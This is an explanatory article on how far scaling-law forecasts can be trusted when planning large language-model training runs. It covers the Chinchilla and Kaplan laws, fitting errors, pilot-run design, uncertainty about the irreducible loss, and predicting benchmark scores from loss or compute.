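# How far scaling laws can be trusted when planning large AI training runs with limited chips and data

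## What a scaling-law forecast says and what is decided with it

A scaling law is a formula that relates the quality of a language model's predictions to the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs (pilot runs) and use it to forecast what a much larger run will achieve.

According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), developers usually know in advance how many chips they have and how long they can use them, and they can do the full-size run only once. They therefore need a forecast to decide, before starting, how large to make the model, how much text to collect, and whether the expected gain justifies using the chips at all.

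*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a common shortcut in fitting scaling laws, using Meta's published pilot runs for its Llama 3 models and a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. It finds that the shortcut makes the planned model somewhat too small. The estimated waste is 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% confidence interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. This is a cheap mistake for a run of that size, and the formula shows why.

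### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining, the stage that most scaling laws describe, adjusts a model to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The loss measures the model's prediction error on held-out text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 13.5%. Some papers call this loss log-perplexity.

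N stands for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D for the number of tokens it processes in training. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For the standard design of language model, the transformer, a simple approximation ties the three together:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Many current models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, and Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, replace the six with a constant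 that depends on how one counts operations.

The best-known scaling law, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where fitting supplies the five constants E, A, B, α and β. E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model with unlimited data would sometimes be surprised by the next token. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and B/D^β the penalty for stopping after a finite amount of text. Those two penalties make up the reducible loss, which is all that more chips or more data can buy down.

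Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, supplied the constants that several later studies use. Working at the research institute Epoch AI, they recovered 240 data points from a published figure and re-fitted the formula, because the original fit contained errors:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard error on each exponent is about 0.02.

### How the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws came to agree

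Researchers disagreed early on about how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore make its model more than five times larger but less than double its text. Developers followed this advice when they built models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

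Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate how to split compute between model size and training data. The methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that as compute increases, parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. At the scales they considered, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, which was four times larger. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task, and the law is usually named after it.

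Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used algebra to explain most of the difference between Kaplan's result and Chinchilla's. Kaplan's group had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of the parameters in a large model but can be half or more in a very small one. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's law to Kaplan's range of model sizes and counted parameters his way, they obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models of at most 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

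Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the more laborious route of over 900 training runs, with models of up to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's set-up and found an exponent of 0.84 to 0.86, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's group had before adjusting for batch size. Then they corrected one thing at a time:

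- Counting the compute of the model's final layer brought the exponent down to 0.70.
- Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which training gradually picks up speed, brought it to 0.60. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that the smallest models had barely left it by the time they should have stopped.
- Matching the later slowdown of learning to the length of each run, which Hoffmann's group had suspected was the main cause, moved it only to 0.57.
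- Tuning the batch size and optimiser settings for each model size gave 0.50 to 0.52, and did so without any slowdown at all.

Porian's evidence is the stronger of the two because it comes from changing real runs step by step, and Porian attributes less of the error to parameter counting than the other study does. But both studies trace the error to the smallest models, where overheads that become negligible at scale still make up a large share of the total, so a line that fit those models well gave wrong forecasts for larger ones.

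A later check also supports the 20-to-1 ratio. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ from those implied by the models' stated dimensions by up to 15.2%. They re-ran the fit under three readings of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. The discrepancy therefore barely affects the ratio, but every fit assumed the additive formula, so these results don't test whether that formula has the right shape.

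### From the split to the compute exponent

Under the additive formula the best split follows from a few lines of calculus. For a fixed budget C the developer can choose N freely, and D is then C/(6N). The reducible loss becomes

A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Setting its derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, at the best split one per cent more parameters and one per cent more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

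N_opt = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

When α and β are nearly equal both powers are close to one half, which is Chinchilla's rule of equal growth. Putting N_opt and D_opt back into the two penalties, each turns out to shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the re-fitted exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or 0.178, which matches Pearce and Song's figure. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, a cut of about a third. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. For Hoffmann's original constants, Pearce and Song give an exponent of 0.155, with which ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% and halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute.

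At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the re-fitted formula gives an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what Chinchilla used. The predicted loss is 1.97 nats, of which only 0.16 is reducible. A budget ten times larger would cut the reducible part by about a third, but this would lower the total by less than 3%, to about 1.92. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much it improves performance on the tasks people care about, which the formula doesn't predict.

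The same constants explain why Czech's misallocation wasted so little compute. Near the best split, the loss curve is almost flat. A model twice the ideal size, trained on half the ideal amount of text, does only as well as an ideal run with about 16% less compute. Larger errors waste more. A well-proportioned run could match the loss of a 280-billion-parameter model trained at Gopher's budget with a little over half the compute.

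Errors of that size may still occur if the additive formula has the wrong shape. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, working at Meta, found that it is accurate when model size and data are in balance but drifts when one greatly exceeds the other. It assumes that the benefit of extra data does not depend on the size of the model, and their measurements showed that it does. Their alternative raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

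L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this formula reduces to Chinchilla's law. At the compute of today's largest runs, the two formulas give optimal token-to-parameter ratios that differ by a factor of 100, and the new formula matched the measured optima more closely. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla constants, a ratio wrong by a factor of 100 would waste more than four-fifths of the compute. A developer that measures the best ratio directly at several compute budgets depends less on the choice of formula.

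Videau and colleagues write that frontier developers in practice rely almost entirely on a simpler curve. They fix the ratio of tokens to parameters and fit loss against compute C alone, as a constant floor plus a power of C. This can work because, as the derivation above shows, compute determines both the parameter count and the token count when the split between them is held at or near its best.

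### Loss, ability and calendar date

People use the word "scaling" for three different forecasts, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence about another.

A scaling law in the strict sense forecasts loss from compute for a fixed method. The date is not an input, so a developer that repeated last year's run with the same method would get the same loss, however much the rest of the field had advanced.

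Forecasting ability from loss requires a second curve that relates loss to downstream performance, meaning scores on tasks people care about. This relationship can be loose, and the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla would not have been enough to predict their results on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. On WikiText-103, a standard set of held-out articles, Hoffmann and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher, a difference of 0.08 in loss. On MMLU, Chinchilla's average accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

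A forecast of progress by calendar date covers the whole field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that places many benchmarks and AI systems on a single scale, a capability index, so that systems from different years can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Extending the trend of the best scores gives a forecast. That trend reflects both growth in compute and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same result with less compute. According to Epoch AI's summary of the Rosetta Stone work, the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. To combine both influences in one number, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some reference date.

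The date trend can also change while the loss curve stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a pretrained model attempts tasks and receives a reward for successful answers or actions. Chinchilla's formula has no term for this stage, so a forecaster who extended the loss curve perfectly in 2023 would still have missed the acceleration. Nor is the acceleration evidence that pretraining began to produce larger gains.

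*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a researcher's essay, draws the same boundary. It treats a pretrained model as a compressed approximation of its training data, whose fidelity depends on the model's capacity and how well training can use that capacity. The essay sets RL aside as a case that would further change this account.

### One recipe over one fitted range

A scaling law normally describes a single training recipe. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* says that the models used for the fit should share an architecture and a training distribution and differ only in parameter count and amount of training data. If the recipe changes, the constants may change too. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that higher-quality text favours fewer tokens per parameter. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling-law papers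 and found that differences in the formula, the training set-up and the fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers report too little for anyone to check. The exponent 0.178 is therefore a useful reference point, but a developer with a different architecture and corpus has to measure its own.

A scaling exponent depends on the range over which it was measured as much as on the training recipe. Zhao and Ren describe it as a property of one model family over that range. Kaplan's law, for example, has no irreducible loss, so it predicts that every tenfold increase in compute will reduce the total loss by about 12%, indefinitely. Pearce and Song showed that a curve of this kind fits well over Kaplan's small models when parameters are counted as Kaplan counted them. But at Gopher's budget, which is outside that range, the re-fitted Chinchilla formula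 predicts a reduction of less than 3% for the same tenfold increase.

A forecast's extrapolation ratio measures how far it reaches beyond its evidence. It is the compute of the planned run divided by that of the largest pilot run. In one of Hoffmann's three methods, the pilot budgets stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the recommendation for Chinchilla reached about 190 times further. The recommendation held up, though Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only two comparable runs at that scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. They also saw signs that the trend curves, which would make the best large models smaller than a straight-line fit predicts. All their runs used less than one full pass through the data, so the fit provides no evidence for a developer that must train on the same text repeatedly.

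## Fitting the curve and measuring its error

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known forecast made with a large extrapolation ratio. OpenAI fitted a power law in compute plus a constant floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using its partial results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

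So a forecast across a ratio of 10,000 can succeed. But this was one success that OpenAI chose to publish, and it released too little about the pilot runs for anyone to repeat the fit. Researchers have since tested forecasts on runs with published details and found errors ranging from a fraction of a per cent to more than a third of the loss, depending largely on how they trained the pilots and fitted the curve.

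### Choosing the pilot runs

Pilot runs have to use little compute, but an error in the fitted exponent matters more the further the forecast extrapolates. Zhao and Ren show that its effect grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation ratio, so extrapolating by a factor of 100 instead of 10 doubles it. The spread of pilot sizes also matters, because it is hard to estimate the slope from models of nearly the same size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many neighbouring ones.

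*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* provides the broadest evidence on how many pilots to train, drawing on 485 published models from more than 40 families. For each family, the researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to all but the largest models, then compared its forecast with the loss those largest models reached. Pilots closer in size to the target usually gave better forecasts, but the effect was neither strong nor consistent. Adding more models, even small ones, also helped, and the researchers call five a safe number. In the Pythia family, the pilots reliably forecast the loss of a model 34 times larger, although the very smallest models were of no use.

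A common mistake is to include tiny or oddly proportioned models because they take very little compute to train. The planner can detect it by refitting without them and checking whether the exponents change. Besiroglu and colleagues left five such runs out of their main fit. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute.

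### Tuning every size

Every run has hyperparameters, settings the developer picks in advance, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters). A scaling law describes the best loss attainable at each size, so a pilot run with badly chosen hyperparameters produces a point above the curve.

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning the pilots need. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on a model size of 268 million:

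- With 4 combinations of settings tried at each size, no scaling law was visible.
- With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit.
- With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly.
- With 256, the forecast was accurate.

Developers commonly try only a small grid of settings, which may be enough for a large model but not for a small one. In the same experiments, the share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Small models need more tuning, but each run also takes much less compute. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

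Other refinements mattered less, though some still had large effects. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and text length halved the squared error of the forecast, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut it by 98%. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law for loss, even though the choice of counting method had distorted Kaplan's split of compute.

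Poor tuning at one size distorts the whole forecast. To trace the effect, Lourie and colleagues treat the fit as roughly a straight line through the logarithms of scale and loss. Suppose that the irreducible loss is known and that four pilots use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute. The planner wants a forecast for a run of 100,000 units, which is an extrapolation ratio of 100. If y₁ to y₄ are the logarithms of the pilots' reducible losses, ordinary least squares gives

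forecast = −0.8y₁ − 0.1y₂ + 0.6y₃ + 1.3y₄

A 1% error in the largest pilot therefore moves the forecast by 1.3% in the same direction. A 1% error in the smallest moves it by 0.8% in the opposite direction, and the second pilot has little effect. If poor tuning leaves the smallest model's reducible loss 5% too high, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast is about 4% too low. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.178, the large run would then need about a quarter more compute than planned to reach the forecast loss.

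Lourie and colleagues also estimate how quickly further tuning reduces the error. With M random combinations of settings, the expected gap to the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which the settings still affect the result. Doubling the number of trials cuts the gap by only about 30% when γ is 4, but by three-quarters when γ is 1, as they found for their larger models. They use both results to plan how to divide a fixed pilot budget, with very many runs at the smallest size and few at the largest, and they accept more error at sizes near the middle of the range. They have not yet carried out this plan.

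### Allowing for random variation

Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds end at slightly different losses, because the seed sets the model's initial parameters. The Hitchhiker's Guide puts this difference at up to about 4% of the loss. This variation can cancel the benefit of a larger pilot. In the Pythia family, for example, one unusual model with 2.8 billion parameters made the forecast worse, although it was closer in size to the target than the other pilots.

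A planner who trains one model per size cannot easily tell an unlucky seed from a real bend in the curve. The Guide reports that cross-validation, which fits the curve to some of the pilot runs and tests it on the others, failed to expose the bad run. It describes repeating every size several times as wasteful and recommends using the compute for additional sizes instead, since each new size adds information about the slope as well as averaging out the noise. But a planner needs some repeated runs to measure the noise directly, and repeating one or two of the smaller sizes takes little compute.

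In the example with four pilots, independent errors of 1% in the reducible loss at each size would produce a forecast error of about 1.6%. Averaging four seeds at every size would halve the forecast error.

### Choosing a formula and fitting it

The next step is to choose the shape of the curve. A formula with no floor is the simplest, but *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* notes that early fits that implicitly set the floor to zero got biased exponents. A formula with more constants is not always more accurate. Videau and colleagues compared their six-constant Skaling formula with Chinchilla's five-constant formula and the nine-constant Farseer. Farseer was less accurate than Skaling in most of their tests. They tried several optimisers on Farseer, including its designers' own procedure, and could not get a substantially better fit, so its flexibility may have made it harder to fit.

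Researchers usually find the constants by minimising the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Many measure this gap with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that one unusual run cannot dominate the fit. A numerical optimiser adjusts the constants step by step until the fit stops improving. Because it can stop at a poor solution, researchers run it from many starting points and keep the best result.

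Some planners also fit the curve to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The Hitchhiker's Guide found that using losses from checkpoints as well as finished runs greatly improved its forecasts, provided it left out the start of each run. For some model families, including Pythia and OPT, errors above 15% fell to between 4% and 10% when it excluded the first 10 billion tokens. A checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for a finished run because the learning rate has not yet come down. This may not matter when forecasts are already off by several per cent, but finished runs are safer for a planner who needs an error below 1%.

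### What went wrong in the Chinchilla fit

In the third of their three methods, which fitted the full formula, Hoffmann's group at DeepMind mistakenly averaged the Huber loss over their runs instead of summing it. With more than 400 runs, this made the loss several hundred times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before reaching the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the cause after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first analysis.

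Rounding made the problem worse. The paper printed the exponent on training data as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a typical run of 100 billion tokens, this difference alone raises the part of the predicted loss due to limited data by about 13%.

Three signs pointed to a problem with the fit. The printed formula's errors were not centred on zero. Its recommended ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter contradicted the ratio of about 20 from the other two methods. And the confidence interval on the exponent for model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was impossibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. They used bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of runs from the original set, with repeats, and refitting the curve, thousands of times over, and obtained an 80% interval roughly 50 times wider.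 The published interval was too narrow because of the same fault, as the optimiser had also stopped early on every resampled set and so returned nearly the same answer each time.

The flawed constants did not determine how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which used 20 tokens per parameter. But other researchers started from them, including some who studied how to divide spending between training a model and running it. Kaplan's law is still the clearest case of a faulty scaling law that misdirected real budgets.

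The flawed constants would have done a planner fairly little harm as a guide to the split between parameters and tokens. Under the re-fitted formula, training at 70 tokens per parameter with Gopher's budget would waste about 15% of the compute. The constants were much worse at forecasting loss. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of the pilots, the original unrounded constants and the re-fitted ones both predict a loss of 2.53 nats. But for Chinchilla itself, the original constants predict 1.92 and the re-fitted ones predict 1.97. On the re-fitted curve, lowering the loss from 1.97 to 1.92 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute.

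### Testing the forecast on larger runs

Two curves can agree on the pilot runs and still differ widely on larger ones, so a good fit to the pilots doesn't show which curve is right. The planner should set aside the largest pilot runs, fit the curve to the smaller ones, and measure how far its forecasts miss. Setting aside runs at random is a common mistake, because most of them will fall between runs used in the fit and so won't test how well the curve predicts larger runs.

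Videau and colleagues' results show that a low error on runs held out at random can be a misleading guide to a formula's accuracy on larger runs. In their set of 134 training runs, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.2% of the variation in loss among the held-out runs, with an average error of 0.81%. When they used it to forecast three larger runs of about 10^22 FLOP, roughly ten times the largest in the set, the average error rose to 5.17%. The Skaling formula's error rose only from 0.33% to 0.70%.

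The difference grew when they fitted both formulas to a set of pilots that used about a fifth of the compute. This set combined small models trained on varying amounts of text with models of varying size trained on little text. Skaling's error on the three large runs was then 1.15%, while Chinchilla's was 14.63%. Whether a low-compute set of pilots is good enough therefore depends on which formula the planner fits.

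Their largest test used 404 runs from the Farseer project, with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters. They sorted the runs into 14 groups by the ratio of tokens to parameters and held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, 112 in all. Skaling predicted the loss of these runs with an average error of 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the Chinchilla formula. Fitting a separate curve of loss against compute to each group, which is close to what frontier developers do in practice, had an average error of 0.99%. This simpler method was slightly more accurate than Skaling between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, a range many planners would want to use, with an error of 0.77% against 0.88%.

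The new formula isn't always more accurate. On seven still larger Farseer runs, with up to 25 billion parameters, its error was 2.31%, compared with 2.46% for the Chinchilla formula. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the two were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues also did all these tests on finished runs, whose losses were already known.

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 small runs and forecast the results of five larger models before training them. The models were transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in physics experiments. The larger models used up to 113 times the compute of the largest of the small runs. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

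These figures overstate the law's accuracy. The measured losses of the five models ranged only from 0.7859 to 0.7583, so a small error in the predicted loss was a large error in the predicted improvement. The law predicted that the loss would fall by 0.0240 from the smallest model to the largest, 13% less than the measured 0.0276. From the second smallest to the largest, it predicted a fall of 0.0165, 34% more than the measured 0.0123. The models were also trained on particle data, so the test is better evidence for the procedure than for any particular accuracy on language models.

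The Hitchhiker's Guide reports much larger errors, typically 4% at best. The worst example it highlights is a 37% error in a forecast for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, which was based on models of up to 8.7 billion parameters and used some constants borrowed from another model family. Forecasting was still better than assuming that the target model would do no better than the best pilot, which gave an average error of 18%.

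The difference from the errors below 1% probably comes more from the runs than from the formula. The Guide used models that developers had already published, many of which were not designed for fitting a curve. Videau's group used near-optimal settings for each run, and Uslu's group tried several learning rates and seeds at each size and kept the best. Planners can reasonably hope for an error of around 1% at ratios of 10 to 100 if they tune their pilot runs carefully, but should expect several times that if they use other people's runs.

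### From an error in loss to an error in compute

The Guide considers a 4% error good enough for many decisions, because it found no widely adopted change to model design with a reported benefit below 4%. That error is far too large for choosing a training budget. Compute can affect only the small reducible part of a large model's loss, and that part falls so slowly that making up even a small shortfall takes a great deal of compute.

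As an example, take the compute exponent of 0.178 from the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, with an uncertainty of 0.01 either way. This is roughly what the standard errors of 0.02 on the two underlying exponents imply if both are wrong in the same direction; if they are independent, it is nearer 0.007. Suppose that the curve is exactly right at the largest pilot and that the extrapolation ratio is 100. The relative uncertainty in the reducible loss is then

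0.01 × ln(100) ≈ 0.046, or about 5%

To convert this into compute, one divides by the exponent:

0.046 / 0.178 ≈ 0.26, and e^0.26 ≈ 1.30

If the actual loss is higher than forecast by that much, the developer needs about 30% more compute to reach the forecast loss. At Gopher's budget, the discrepancy is less than 0.4% of the total loss. With a ratio of 10,000, as in the GPT-4 forecast, the same uncertainty in the exponent would produce an error of about 10% in the reducible loss, and making up for it would take 68% more compute.

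Even this is optimistic, because a fitted line is most certain near the middle of the pilots. If the pilots span a factor of 100 in compute, the middle is a factor of 10 below the largest one, which extends the extrapolation by the same factor. The uncertainty then rises to about 7% of the reducible loss and 47% of the compute, not counting error in the overall height of the line.

The table applies the same conversion to the held-out errors for a run with Gopher's budget. Under the re-fitted formula, that run has a loss of 1.97 nats, of which 0.16 is reducible. The last column gives the factor by which the developer would have to multiply its compute to make up for a loss that came out too high by the error shown. These figures are illustrations, since every model family has its own floor and exponent.

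| Source of the error | Error in total loss | Share of reducible loss | Compute needed to make it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skaling formula, 112 held-out runs (Videau and colleagues) | 0.60% | 7.5% | 1.5 times |
| Separate curve for each token ratio, same runs | 0.99% | 12% | 1.9 times |
| Chinchilla formula, same runs | 2.34% | 29% | 4.2 times |
| Best typical result in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* | 4% | 50% | 9.8 times |

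The same percentage error in total loss matters more at larger scale, because less of the loss is left to reduce. At Gopher's budget, an error of 0.1% in total loss is equivalent to about 7% of the compute, and at ten times that budget it is equivalent to about 10%. A planner who reports only the percentage error in total loss will therefore make the forecast look more useful than it is. The error as a share of the reducible loss is more informative. It should be reported with the extrapolation ratio at which it was measured, because an error measured at a ratio of 10 is weak evidence about a forecast at a ratio of 1,000.

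### The trouble with an uncertain floor

So far, the worked example has treated the irreducible loss as known, but no run reaches it. The planner has to infer it from how the curve flattens, and the curve flattens very little across pilot runs whose loss is still far above it. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) uses a toy simulation to illustrate how tricky it is to fit scaling laws in practice, and a short calculation can show the effect of a wrong estimate of the irreducible loss.

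Suppose the re-fitted Chinchilla formula is exactly true, with its floor of 1.82 nats, and a planner trains well-proportioned, noise-free pilots at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. The planner wrongly assumes Hoffmann's original floor of 1.69 and fits a power law to the loss above it. The fit misses each pilot's loss by less than a quarter of a per cent, which random variation between seeds could easily hide. But the low floor has pushed the fitted exponent down from 0.178 to 0.152. At 10^23 FLOP, 100 times the largest pilot, the planner forecasts a loss of 2.00 when the true loss is 2.03. Reaching the forecast loss would take nearly three times the planned compute.

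The same trade-off appears in real data. When Videau and colleagues switched from the Chinchilla formula to Skaling, the fitted floor fell from 1.75 to 1.14 nats on their own runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer runs. Their runs determine the total loss well, but none is large enough to show how much of it is permanent, so they do not conclude that the loss could fall almost to zero. Uslu and colleagues likewise found that any floor from zero to about 0.2 fitted their pilots almost equally well, yet their forecast at 113 times the compute was accurate. An uncertain floor causes limited error while the target loss is still far above it, but the error grows as the forecast extends further. Even with the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, the standard error on the floor is 0.03 nats, or about a fifth of the reducible loss at Gopher's budget. Some of that error cancels out in a forecast because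 a fit with a lower floor also has a lower exponent, but not all of it does, as the calculation above shows.

Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, all small by current standards. The curves agreed closely near the model sizes used for fitting but diverged when extended to larger models, because the estimates of the floor varied so much between samples.

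The way the floor is fitted can reverse a choice between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The "pre-norm" version was better at the sizes they trained. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed and the "post-norm" version appeared better at large scale, but with one shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because they trusted the curves most near the sizes they had trained.

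## Predicting task performance from loss or compute

A loss forecast is in nats, but the people who pay for a training run want to know what the model will be able to do. The Delphi models show how much the two kinds of forecast can differ in accuracy. The Marin Community trained these models with one recipe, on budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Before the largest run, the team registered a forecast of its final loss, using pilots about 300 times smaller. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to the Marin Community's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026).

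van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, looked at the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 25.9% of them. A standard curve fitted to the scores of smaller Delphi models came out 12 points too low, even though the largest of those models had a tenth of the compute.

### Two routes from compute to a score

In a two-step forecast, the planner predicts loss from compute and then converts loss into a score with a second curve, often an S-shaped one:

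L(C) = E + K/C^a

score = b + h/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The planner fits E, K and a to the pilot runs' losses, and the other four constants to pairs of losses and scores. The score rises from b, roughly the score from guessing, towards a ceiling of b + h. It is halfway between the two when the loss reaches L₀, and k sets how steep the rise is.

Any error in the loss forecast carries over to the score forecast. The difference between Gopher and Chinchilla is roughly one MMLU point per 0.01 nats of loss. Two models give only a crude rate, but at that rate a 1% error in a loss of 1.97 nats would shift the MMLU forecast by about 2 points. The curve that converts loss to score adds its own error, because two models with the same loss can have different scores.

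To reduce that second error, many planners replace the loss on general text with the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. The Marin team did this because its models scored near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, while the probabilities they assigned to correct answers improved smoothly. But pilot runs that score near chance can't show how those probabilities translate into scores, so the team fitted the curve from probability to score on other developers' models, for which the relationship may be different.

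A direct forecast leaves out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, working at Apple, use

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero:

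Q = (score − guessing score)/(1 − guessing score)

As compute grows, Q approaches 1, so the basic formula implies that enough compute would produce a perfect score. The paper also gives a version with a lower ceiling, since some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers.

In the direct formula, a small relative error r in A/C^α shifts the forecast by about r × Q × (−ln Q). The shift is largest when Q is about 37%, where a 10% error moves the forecast by 3.7 points. At 90%, the same error moves it by less than one point. Scores are therefore hardest to forecast in the middle of their rise, where a larger run would bring the biggest gains.

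### How many tasks follow a simple curve

The best-known pessimistic evidence comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and asked whether each score followed

score = a·e^(cL) + b

which is a straight line once the loss L has been put through an exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did so closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend at all.

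Small changes in set-up, such as the choice of text used to measure loss, also altered the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, both groups of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, training on C4 appeared much better, although the models and their test scores had not changed. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training text looked better.

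They then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study and found clear differences on three:

- CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer choices.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study and none in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses.
- MMLU scores rose in both, but with very different shapes and amounts of noise.

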